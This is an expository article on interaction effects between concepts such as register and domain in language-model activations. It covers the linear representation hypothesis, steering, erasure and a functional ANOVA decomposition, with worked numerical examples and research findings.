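# Interaction effects between concepts in language-model activations

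## Activations, concepts and the additive picture

An interaction effect between two concepts occurs in a language model when the way the model encodes one depends on the other. For example, when a model processes a hospital discharge summary, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text, including its register (formal) and its subject (medical). In the additive picture, each list is the sum of a part for "formal", a part for "medical", and parts for whatever else the text contains. The "medical" part would then be the same in the discharge summary as in a casual message to a friend about a blood test. If that part changes with the register, the two concepts interact, and no single list of numbers represents "medical" in every text.

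Much practical work assumes that the additive picture holds. Researchers look for a concept by looking for its part of the activation, and they try to strengthen or remove the concept by adding or subtracting that part. Whether the picture holds in trained models is an empirical question. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), for example, examines two variables, one tied to a document's language and one to its topic, and reports that their joint encoding is close to additive, with a measurable deviation.

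### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first uses a table learned in training to convert each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer performs the same kind of calculation with its own learned settings. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early model, has activations of 768 numbers, and larger models use several thousand. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and the difference between two activations as an arrow from one point to the other.

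Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from other token positions, while the feedforward component works on the vector at one position alone. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream, a view of the architecture associated with Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After $L$ layers the activation is

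$$h^{(L)} = e + \sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(a^{(j)} + m^{(j)}\right),$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector and $a^{(j)}$ and $m^{(j)}$ are what the attention and feedforward components of layer $j$ added. McCormick (2025) draws from this the lesson that the entire process is additive. The sum even carries through to the output. A final matrix turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token, and teaching notes from the Bau Lab show that one can move this matrix inside the sum, and so split every score into one contribution per component, if one sets aside a rescaling step.

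The residual stream is a sum, but it need not be additive in concepts. The terms of the sum are the outputs of components, such as the attention component of layer 7, rather than concepts such as "formal" or "medical". Each component computes its output as a non-linear function of the running total, so the output can depend on a combination of concepts. Suppose that "formal" and "medical" each raise the input of some unit in a feedforward component by 1, and that the unit outputs only the excess over 1.5. It outputs 0 for formal legal text and for casual medical text, but 0.5 for formal medical text. The unit therefore adds a vector to the residual stream only when both concepts are present.

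The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that adding a vector $v$ to an activation at an early layer does not simply shift the activation at a later layer by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because every component in between recomputes its contribution from the altered input. An activation can also be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs even in a network whose layers overwrite their input, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. The essay grants that residual connections probably make additive structure easier for a network to learn. This is a claim about what training tends to produce, so only measurements on trained models can establish it.

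### From word analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts combine by addition is older than the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found regularities in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" roughly matched the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". This is a simple case of the additive picture, in which "queen" is the sum of a part for royalty and a part for gender.

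Researchers turned the observation into a test. As *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) writes it, two word pairs $(a, a^*)$ and $(b, b^*)$ that share a relation should satisfy

$$b + (a^* - a) \approx b^*,$$

so that the step from France to Paris, taken from China, should arrive at Beijing. Scores on the test turned out to depend heavily on the choice of words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount that GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on earlier analogy tests and fell below 30% on a larger collection. A low score is ambiguous, though: the vectors may lack the regularity, or the arithmetic may be a poor way to detect it, and *Analogies minus analogy test* complains that critics have often run the two together.

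The linear representation hypothesis, which grew out of these findings, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making it popular, and count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

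Neither form settles how the parts for different concepts combine. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, some much stronger than others. One is that the offset between paired items is constant, as in the parallelogram. Another is that the whole activation equals a baseline plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. A third is only that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers recovers the concept. This third claim can be true of a model whose concepts interact, so evidence that a concept is "linear" in that sense doesn't establish whether the additive picture holds.

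Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise. For them a concept is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation, such as male to female or English to French. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values makes sense, and these two qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A concept then has a linear representation if the difference vectors of all its word pairs point the same way. Writing $\gamma(y)$ for the vector that the model uses to score the output word $y$, this means

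$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha_1 v, \qquad \gamma(\text{reine}) - \gamma(\text{roi}) = \alpha_2 v,$$

with $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both positive. The definition does not ask for $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, and the additive picture does. If the step from male to female were twice as long in French as in English, gender would still pass Park and colleagues' test, yet gender and language would interact.

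Their experiment used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical. For each word pair, they measured how well its difference vector lined up with the average difference of the concept's other pairs, and compared the result with 100,000 random word pairs. The genuine pairs lined up much better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

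This is good evidence for shared directions, but it falls well short of covering formal medical text. The theory concerns the final layer, where the model scores output words, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Their word pairs must also be single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises this restriction for ignoring wider context, which matters here because register is often a property of a whole passage. "Medical" also has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) later extended the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, with "animal" as an example.

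The 2023 paper measured angles in a way that should make causally separable concepts perpendicular, and most of its concept pairs were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges this finding, and Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The additive picture does not depend on whether concepts are perpendicular, because two vectors at any angle can still add exactly.

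### Concept directions, probes, steering and erasure

To find a direction for "medical" in the middle of a model, researchers usually collect texts with the concept and texts without it, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

$$v_{\text{medical}} = \bar{h}_{\text{medical}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}.$$

The result is a concept direction, $v$. Averaging over many texts cancels out incidental differences in wording, but $v$ still includes any systematic difference between the two groups, even an unintended one. Some methods use very little text. For example, *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Activation Addition, which takes its vectors from contrasting prompts such as "love" and "hate".

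A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Its accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A probe's weights are not a concept direction, although both are lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues stress that a probe measures activations while a difference vector moves them, and that converting between the two requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

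Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, usually a multiple $\alpha v$ of a concept direction, to change one property of the output. Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 along the male-to-female direction after the words "Long live the". As they raised $\alpha$, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at the highest setting "king" was no longer in the top five. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis the basis of steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes an ideal case in which concepts are encoded linearly along perpendicular directions, so steering would change only its target. Steering often falls short of this ideal in practice.

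Erasure aims to alter activations so that nobody can recover the concept from them, at least with a linear probe. The simplest method projects out the concept direction. If $u$ is that direction scaled to length one, the method replaces each activation $h$ with $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, which has a value of zero along $u$. Steering and erasure can use the same vector. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests, which computed a single difference of averages, added it to activations in one experiment and projected it out in another. The vector's length affects the result only when the vector is added, because projection uses only its direction.

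Estimating what to erase is harder than the formula suggests. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) ran short biographies, labelled by gender and by 28 professions, through BERT, an older language model. They estimated a gender subspace, meaning a small set of directions, with an ordinary linear classifier and with LEACE, a standard erasure method. Gender was as easy to recover from either subspace as from the full activation. But removing the classifier's subspace left a good deal of gender information behind, while removing LEACE's left very little. Two estimates of the same concept can therefore disagree, even without considering whether the concept changes with context.

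### Crossing the concepts

Ordinary text is poor material for answering that last question because concepts are correlated in it. If most medical text in a collection is formal, then "medical minus other" also captures some formality. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how such correlations can mislead, using a toy language in which the verb "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Suppose a model encodes the choice of verb on one axis and grammatical number on another, and a researcher erases exactly the number axis. The number can still be inferred perfectly from the verb, so the erasure fails by the usual statistical measure. The researcher could pass that test only by erasing the verb as well.

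The remedy is to collect or write texts in which the concepts vary independently, with every domain appearing in every register. Statisticians call this a full-factorial, or crossed, design. A concept that the researcher varies is a factor, the values it takes are its levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which applies the design to prompts, has three factors (format, persona and urgency) with three levels each, hence 27 cells. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) crosses lexical items with classes to study how models represent words. For register and domain, the smallest version has four cells:

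| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | a discharge summary | a court judgment |
| Casual | a message about a blood test | a message about a parking fine |

The average activation over the texts in a cell is the cell mean, written $\mu$ below. A researcher needs all four cell means. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) explains why for a design with the same shape, whose factors are whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Subtracting one corner of the table from the opposite corner, such as casual legal from formal medical, gives a vector that blends both factors. Averaging the medical-minus-legal differences from the two registers isolates the domain. Any interaction cancels out of that average, so it gives a clean estimate of the domain effect but cannot be used to detect an interaction.

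To detect one, the two differences have to stay apart:

$$v_{\text{formal}} = \mu_{\text{formal, medical}} - \mu_{\text{formal, legal}}, \qquad v_{\text{casual}} = \mu_{\text{casual, medical}} - \mu_{\text{casual, legal}}.$$

If $v_{\text{formal}}$ and $v_{\text{casual}}$ are equal, the four cell means form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" were supposed to, and "the medical direction", taken relative to legal text, is a single vector. Suppose instead that activations had only two numbers, and that $v_{\text{formal}} = (3, 1)$ while $v_{\text{casual}} = (3, -1)$. The average is $(3, 0)$. A probe using the first number could separate medical from legal text equally well in both registers, and a researcher might report a single medical direction. But adding $(3, 0)$ to a legal text would not reproduce the medical shift in either register, because it leaves out the change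 in the second number, which is $+1$ in formal text and $-1$ in casual text.

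## What an interaction between two concepts is

The medical-minus-legal difference can change with register by a little or a lot, and in any direction. To measure this change, and to handle factors with more than two levels, researchers split each cell mean into parts that belong to one factor alone and a remainder, called the interaction, that belongs to the combination.

### The decomposition

Let $m(i,j)$ be the cell mean for level $i$ of one factor and level $j$ of the other, such as $m(\text{medical}, \text{formal})$. The symbol $\mu$, with no subscript, now stands for the grand mean. Then

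$$m(i,j) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(j) + \gamma(i,j).$$

Every term is a vector as long as the activation, and every term comes from averaging. If the factors have $I$ and $J$ levels,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j} m(i,j), \qquad \alpha(i) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} m(i,j) - \mu, \qquad \beta(j) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i} m(i,j) - \mu,$$

$$\gamma(i,j) = m(i,j) - \mu - \alpha(i) - \beta(j).$$

Here $\alpha(\text{medical})$ is the main effect of "medical", which is the average over the medical cells minus the average over all cells. $\beta(\text{formal})$ is the main effect of "formal", and $\gamma$ is the interaction.

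The equation holds for any set of cell means, because $\gamma$ is whatever remains after the other terms. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, stress that it is an exact identity rather than an approximation. Writing activations this way therefore assumes nothing about the model. The additive picture further assumes that $\gamma$ is zero, which may not hold. Statisticians call the identity the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition and trace it to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. ANOVA usually comes with significance tests, but Arora and colleagues use the decomposition without them.

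Because the terms are deviations from averages, they cancel when summed. The $\alpha$ vectors sum to zero over the levels of their factor, as do the $\beta$ vectors, and $\gamma$ sums to zero along every row and every column of the table. It follows that the terms are orthogonal on average. For a fixed level $i$, for example,

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \alpha(i)\cdot\gamma(i,j) = \alpha(i)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\gamma(i,j)\Big) = 0.$$

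With all such cross products gone, the squared sizes add up:

$$\operatorname{avg}\,\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2 = \operatorname{avg}\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + \operatorname{avg}\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{avg}\,\lVert\gamma\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the variation between cells. Dividing the last term by it gives the interaction's share of that variation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses this ratio to check whether a transformer's encodings of the current task and the current token add, and treats a small value as confirmation that the additive model is accurate. The sum relies on a balanced design, in which every cell exists and counts equally.

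### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that the four cells of register and domain had the means below.

| Cell | Cell mean $m$ | $\mu + \alpha + \beta$ | Interaction $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, formal | (6.5, 5, 1) | (6, 5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Medical, casual | (5.5, 3, −1) | (6, 3, 0) | (−0.5, 0, −1) |
| Legal, formal | (1.5, 5, −1) | (2, 5, 0) | (−0.5, 0, −1) |
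| Legal, casual | (2.5, 3, 1) | (2, 3, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) |

The four cell means average to $\mu = (4, 4, 0)$. The two medical cells average to $(6, 4, 0)$ and the two legal cells to $(2, 4, 0)$, so the domain effect is $(2, 0, 0)$ for medical and $(-2, 0, 0)$ for legal. The formal cells average to $(4, 5, 0)$ and the casual cells to $(4, 3, 0)$, so the register effect is $(0, 1, 0)$ for formal and $(0, -1, 0)$ for casual. Adding $\mu$ and the two effects for each cell gives the third column, the means the cells would have if the two concepts were additive. Subtracting the third column from the second leaves the interaction, which is the same vector in all four cells apart from its sign.

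The squared lengths are 4 for domain, 1 for register and $0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.25$ for the interaction. They total 6.25, so domain accounts for 64% of the between-cell variation, register for 16% and the interaction for 20%.

The medical-minus-legal difference is $(5, 0, 2)$ in formal text and $(3, 0, -2)$ in casual text. Their average, $(4, 0, 0)$, matches neither, and adding it to the formal legal mean would miss the formal medical mean by $(1, 0, 2)$. The angle between the two differences is about 55 degrees (cosine $11/\sqrt{29 \times 13} \approx 0.57$), even though the interaction accounts for only a fifth of the variation.

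Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gives a formula that explains the turn. If $A$ is the domain effect for "medical" and $I$ is the interaction in the formal medical cell, the two differences are $2(A + I)$ and $2(A - I)$, and their dot product is

$$4\left(\lVert A\rVert^2 - \lVert I\rVert^2\right) = 4\,(4 - 1.25) = 11.$$

The interaction is added to one difference and subtracted from the other, so it moves them apart. If it is as long as the main effect, the two differences are perpendicular. If it is longer, they point in broadly opposite directions, as Shu found for some pairs of facts in the middle layers of three small models. An average direction is then a poor guide to the concept in either context.

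In this example the interaction is orthogonal to the domain effect only on average, meaning that their dot product averages to zero across the cells. In the formal medical cell, the dot product of $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ is 1. In the casual medical cell the interaction changes sign, so the dot product is −1 and cancels the first. Because the interaction lies partly along the domain direction, the medical-minus-legal step along the first number is 5 in formal text but 3 in casual text.

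### The interaction in a regression

Researchers often estimate the terms by regression, fitting an equation with one coefficient for each factor and one for the product of the two. The meaning of the coefficients depends on how the levels become numbers. One scheme codes medical as $a = +1$ and legal as $a = -1$, and formal and casual likewise as $b = \pm 1$:

$$m = \mu + aA + bB + abI.$$

Fitting this equation to the four cells gives $A = (2, 0, 0)$, $B = (0, 1, 0)$ and $I = (0.5, 0, 1)$. The product coefficient $I$ is the interaction $\gamma$ of the formal medical cell, and the interaction in each of the other cells is $I$ multiplied by the sign of $ab$. A statistics tutorial, *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), shows that the columns for $a$, $b$ and $ab$ are uncorrelated in a balanced two-by-two design. Each coefficient is therefore the same whether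 or not the others are in the equation.

The other common scheme, reference coding, makes one level of each factor the baseline. Let $x$ be 1 for medical and 0 for legal, and $z$ be 1 for formal and 0 for casual. The same four means then give

$$m = (2.5, 3, 1) + x\,(3, 0, -2) + z\,(-1, 2, -2) + xz\,(2, 0, 4).$$

The constant is now the mean of the baseline cell, casual legal text, rather than the grand mean. The product coefficient is the difference of the differences, $(5, 0, 2) - (3, 0, -2) = (2, 0, 4)$. It is four times $\gamma$, so anyone who compares interaction sizes between studies has to know the coding.

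Misreading the coefficient on $x$ is a more serious mistake. Software may label it the effect of domain, but $(3, 0, -2)$ is the effect of domain only in casual text. If formal were the baseline, the coefficient would be $(5, 0, 2)$. The register coefficient is just as misleading: $(-1, 2, -2)$ is the step from casual to formal in legal text, whereas the average step is $(0, 2, 0)$. Levy (2014), in *Using R formulae to test for main effects*, states the general rule: when a product term is present, the "main effect" of one variable is its effect where the other variable equals zero. Under reference coding, the default in the widely used statistics program R, zero is the baseline level. Zero is the midpoint between the levels under $\pm 1$ coding, so the coefficient then describes the average effect.

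Levy's artificial data show how much the two readings can differ. A factor with levels $x_1$ and $x_2$ crosses a factor with three levels, and the cell means are about 1, 5 and 3 for $x_1$ and 4, 2 and 3 for $x_2$. Moving from $x_1$ to $x_2$ raises the response by about 3 at the first level of the other factor, lowers it by about 3 at the second and leaves it unchanged at the third. The average effect is close to zero, and Levy's test finds no significant main effect. But a reference-coded regression with the first level of the three-level factor as baseline would give an "effect" of about 3.

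A factor can also be continuous, such as a numerical rating of formality. An interaction then means that the activation changes with the rating at different rates in medical and legal text. *Task Vector Geometry* tests for this by comparing a model that has one set of slopes for all tasks with one that has separate slopes for each task.

### More levels and more factors

In a two-by-two design the interaction vectors all lie along a single line. Larger designs give them more room, up to a maximum of

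$$(I-1)(J-1)$$

independent directions, a number known as the maximum rank. The limit follows from the sums to zero. Once we know $\gamma$ for all cells except those in the last row and the last column, the remaining vectors are whatever brings each sum to zero. Five registers and eight domains allow $4 \times 7 = 28$ directions. The number cannot exceed the length of the activation either, although this rarely matters when activations have thousands of numbers.

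An interaction's rank, the number of directions it spans, is a different property from its size. *Everyone Was Right* uses artificial languages with 60 word forms and four classes, where the maximum rank is $59 \times 3 = 177$. The interactions built into these languages had equal total strength but were spread over 4, 16, 64 or 177 directions. In small networks trained on the languages, the measured size of the interaction hardly depended on the number of directions.

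An interaction can also occur without adding new directions. Suppose that casual text shrinks all the differences between domains by the same proportion but leaves their directions unchanged. The interaction in each cell is then a multiple of that domain's main effect, and domain directions learned in one register remain correct in the other. This is milder than an interaction that changes the directions, because a user who knows the register could correct for it with a single number. A male-to-female step that is twice as long in French as in English would be an interaction of the same kind.

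With a third factor, the decomposition gains a main effect, two more pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. Arora and colleagues write it for three variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ as

$$\phi = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}.$$

The two-way term $h_{AB}$ is the average of the activations over $C$, minus the grand mean and the main effects of $A$ and $B$. The three-way term $h_{ABC}$ is what remains of the activation after subtracting all the other terms. For register, domain and audience, it measures whether the interaction between register and domain changes with the audience.

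Two concepts can have a pairwise interaction of zero and still take part in a three-way one. If register and domain interacted by $(0.5, 0, 1)$ in text for experts and by $(-0.5, 0, -1)$ in text for lay readers, the two would cancel when averaged over the audiences, leaving $h_{AB} = 0$ and the whole effect in $h_{ABC}$. When the third factor has two levels coded $\pm 1$, Shu writes the interaction at each level as the shared part plus or minus the three-way part. Shu applied this to prompts that assign a colour to each of two people and end with a question about one of them. The interaction between the two colours was mostly the same whichever person the question named. The shared part made up 82% to 94% of the two parts' combined squared size, depending on the model.

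In Arora and colleagues' prompts, some information can only appear in interaction terms. Each prompt names two months, such as January and March, then a third, such as May, and the model must supply the month that completes an equal interval, here July. The interval is the number of months from the first month, $A$, to the second, $B$. If $B$ is fixed at March and $A$ runs through the year, every interval occurs exactly once, so the average over $A$ contains no information about the interval. The main effects therefore cannot carry it, and the lowest-order term that can is $h_{AB}$. The answer depends on all three months, so only $h_{ABC}$ can carry it. The number of prompts grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors with twelve levels each need $12^3 = 1{,}728$ prompts for a single wording, and four would need 20,736.

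### Patterns that resemble an interaction

Even when $\gamma$ is exactly zero, several other features of activations can make the encoding of "medical" appear to depend on register, or make an additive description appear inadequate.

Correlated factors often change a concept's measured direction from one collection of texts to another, even when the concepts do not interact. In the additive version of the four cells, the means are $(6, 5, 0)$ and $(6, 3, 0)$ for formal and casual medical text, and $(2, 5, 0)$ and $(2, 3, 0)$ for formal and casual legal text. If 90% of the medical texts are formal and 90% of the legal texts are casual, the average medical text is at $(6, 4.8, 0)$ and the average legal text is at $(2, 3.2, 0)$. The difference is $(4, 1.6, 0)$, whereas in a balanced collection it is $(4, 0, 0)$. The measured medical direction differs between the two collections, although the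 step from legal to medical is $(4, 0, 0)$ in both registers.

Correlation can even produce a false interaction. If we apply the formulas above to the lopsided collection and average over texts instead of cells, the main effects are $(2, 0.8, 0)$ for medical and $(1.6, 1, 0)$ for formal. Subtracting them and the grand mean from the formal medical cell leaves $(-1.6, -0.8, 0)$, even though the cell means are additive. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) states that when the inputs are dependent, the usual averages no longer isolate the pure interaction. A decomposition for dependent inputs can keep each interaction orthogonal to anything that depends on only one of its factors, but it cannot keep the main effects of different factors orthogonal to one another, so the squared sizes need not add up to the total. If every cell contains texts, a simpler fix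 is to compute the cell means first and weight them equally, but no weighting can help if a cell is empty.

Two concepts overlap when their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the domain effect is $\pm(2, 0, 0)$ and the register effect is $\pm(1, 1, 0)$, with no interaction. The directions meet at 45 degrees. Moving a text from legal to medical adds 4 to the first number, which also raises its reading along the register direction, so an observer might conclude that medical text is encoded as more formal. But the step is $(4, 0, 0)$ in both registers, and the cells form an exact parallelogram. In the worked example, the main effects are perpendicular but the concepts interact. Overlap can cause side effects in practice, but we cannot tell from it whether two concepts are additive.

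Some concepts need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B also arrange the months in a circle. A circular arrangement complicates the main effect but doesn't create an interaction, because the decomposition already allows a separate vector $\alpha(i)$ for each month. Month and register would be additive if casual text moved the whole circle by the same vector, but would interact if it shrank or rotated the circle.

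Engels and colleagues similarly divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that each feature lies along a line and that activations are sums of features, and they dispute only the first. They propose that activations are sums of features that can each have several dimensions. They call a feature "irreducible" if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. By this test the circle of months is a single feature, while latitude and longitude may be two. The test concerns the shape that one concept's values form in activation space, and it doesn't detect interactions, in which that shape changes when another concept does.

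Texts within a cell also differ from one another. The formal medical cell might contain a discharge summary at $(8, 5, 1)$ and a drug leaflet at $(5, 5, 1)$, whose average is $(6.5, 5, 1)$. The distance of 3 between them is not part of $\gamma$, which describes only how the cell's average differs from what the main effects predict. Some of the variation within a cell may reflect concepts the experiment didn't vary, such as length or topic. Adding length as a third factor would move the variation associated with length from within cells to between them.

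The interaction's share of the variation depends on whether the total includes variation within cells. *Everyone Was Right* compares words such as "walk" used as nouns and as verbs, with one cell for each word in each class. In the final layer of Pythia 1.4B, one of the models tested, the interaction is about 24% of the variation between cells but about 7% of all the variation among individual occurrences of the words. Most of the gap comes from the contexts in which a word appears. When there are few texts per cell, variation within cells also adds noise to the cell means, which makes $\gamma$ look larger than it is.

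### Dependence on scale and layer

Whether two factors are additive also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 or 0.2 for a hard question, depending on the wording, and 0.4 or 0.8 for an easy one. The better wording adds 0.1 for the hard question and 0.4 for the easy one, so wording and difficulty interact. But it doubles the probability in both cases, so the two factors are additive on a logarithmic scale. Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves order. In the worked example, the third number is higher for medical than for legal in formal text but lower in casual text. Any such rescaling leaves these two differences with opposite signs, so they cannot be equal, as additivity requires.

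*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether a model's probability of answering correctly splits into a part for the fact and a part for the task used to elicit it. The test uses log-probabilities and finds a significant interaction between fact and task. The interaction is also significant on chance-adjusted probabilities at every saved stage of training, and it accounts for 41% of the variance in the final model's unadjusted probabilities. Because the result holds on several scales, it is hard to attribute to the choice of scale.

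Activations have a natural scale, because later components use the numbers as they are, but researchers often transform them before analysis. A linear transformation, such as a rotation or a change of units, cannot create an interaction where there was none, but it can change the interaction's share. Doubling the third number in the worked example turns the interaction into $(0.5, 0, 2)$ and raises its share from 20% to 46%. *Everyone Was Right* divides each number by its standard deviation, because a few numbers in a transformer's activations tend to be far larger than the rest. It also reports the shares without this step. In Pythia 1.4B, the interaction share for nouns and verbs barely changed, from 23.8% to 24.2%, while the share of the main effect of class fell from 12.4% to 8.6%.

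Non-linear transformations can create or remove an interaction. A common one is scaling every activation to length one. In the additive example above, the medical-minus-legal step is $(4, 0, 0)$ in both registers. After the cell means are scaled to length one, the step is about $(0.40, -0.29, 0)$ for formal text and $(0.34, -0.38, 0)$ for casual text. The four cell means have different lengths, so dividing each by its own length distorts the parallelogram.

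Each layer of a model transforms its input non-linearly, so concepts that are additive at one layer can interact at the next. Shu measured the share of between-cell variation due to interaction in the output of attention components at three depths. For prompts that assign attributes to two people, this share rose between the shallow and middle depths from 9% to 49% in GPT-2 Small, from 22% to 82% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9% to 65% in Llama-3.2-1B. For prompts that instead varied whether nouns were singular or plural, it stayed below 10% at all three depths in the same models.

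## Why additivity should hold, and what breaks it

Some concepts stayed nearly additive in Shu's models, although there is no obvious reason why a network of non-linear layers would keep any concepts additive. The usual explanation is that these networks are trained to predict the next token, and if two concepts affect that token independently, a model can store them as a sum without losing accuracy. The sum also needs far fewer dimensions than a separate vector for every combination.

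### Independent effects on the next token

The argument begins at the model's output. A language model gives each possible next token $y$ the score $h \cdot w_y$, where $h$ is the last activation, after a rescaling step, and $w_y$ is the token's output vector. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when we compare two tokens:

$$\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y')} = h\cdot(w_y - w_{y'}).$$

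The main premise is that each concept multiplies the odds between two tokens by a factor that does not depend on the other concept. Suppose the odds of "therefore" against "so" are three times as high in formal text as in casual text, whatever the domain, and twice as high in legal text as in medical text, whatever the register. The odds in formal legal text are then six times those in casual medical text. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the effects of register and domain add in the log-odds.

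The log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so their interaction in a cell is $\gamma(i,j)\cdot(w_y - w_{y'})$, where $\gamma$ is the interaction in $h$. If this is zero for every pair of tokens, $\gamma$ must be perpendicular to every difference between output vectors. With tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, these differences normally span the whole space, so $\gamma = 0$. Therefore, if the concepts have independent effects, the last-layer activations of any model that predicts perfectly must be additive.

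Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, proved a similar result for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space and scores each pairing by a dot product. Captions such as "a red bike" combine a colour and an object. The caption vectors are additive if and only if colour and object are independent given the image, meaning that if we already know the image, learning the caption's colour doesn't help us predict its object. The proof assumes that the image vectors span the whole space, much as the argument above needs varied output vectors. Trager and colleagues note that much of their reasoning also applies to language models.

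Independence can fail even for simple phrases, such as their example "green house", where "house" influences the meaning of "green". They computed main effects from five colours and four objects, then passed the sum of those for "green" and "house" to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It produced houses coloured green, because the main effect of "green" reflects what the word does to most objects. The special meaning of the combination was in the interaction, which the sum leaves out.

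An additive approximation can work well even when the concepts are not additive. Trager and colleagues show that if an image's most likely colour is the same whichever object we assume, and its most likely object is the same whichever colour we assume, then replacing the caption vectors with the grand mean plus main effects leaves the top prediction unchanged. In one collection of labelled photographs, they replaced 28,175 vectors for combinations of attribute and object with 360 vectors for single attributes and objects. Accuracy at naming the exact combination rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. In a second collection, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. These results show that the approximation is useful, but not that the original vectors were additive.

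### One code per combination or one per concept

The argument so far covers only the last layer. Earlier layers can use other codes, because later components can convert them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two such codes for a model that must track several hidden processes.

In their smallest example, two processes generate the text, and each is always in one of two states. From the text so far, a model can work out the probability $p$ that process A is in its first state and the probability $q$ that process B is in its first state. A joint code stores the probability of every combination of states:

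$$\big(pq,\; p(1-q),\; (1-p)q,\; (1-p)(1-q)\big).$$

A factored code stores only $p$ and $q$. If the states of A and B are independent given the text, the factored code loses no information, because the four products follow from $p$ and $q$. But $p$ and $q$ interact in the joint code. When $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the entry $pq$ rises by 0.12 if $p = 0.2$ and by 0.48 if $p = 0.8$. In the factored code, the same change raises one number by 0.6, whatever the value of $p$.

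Independence therefore allows an additive code at earlier layers but does not require one. The case for expecting one rests on size. With $N$ processes of $d$ states each, the joint code varies in $d^N - 1$ dimensions and the factored code in $N(d-1)$. Cell means show the same contrast. Trager and colleagues prove that additive vectors for factors with $n_1, \dots, n_k$ levels span at most

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(n_i - 1)$$

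dimensions. For five registers, eight domains and ten audiences this is 21, whereas a separate direction for every combination would take 400.

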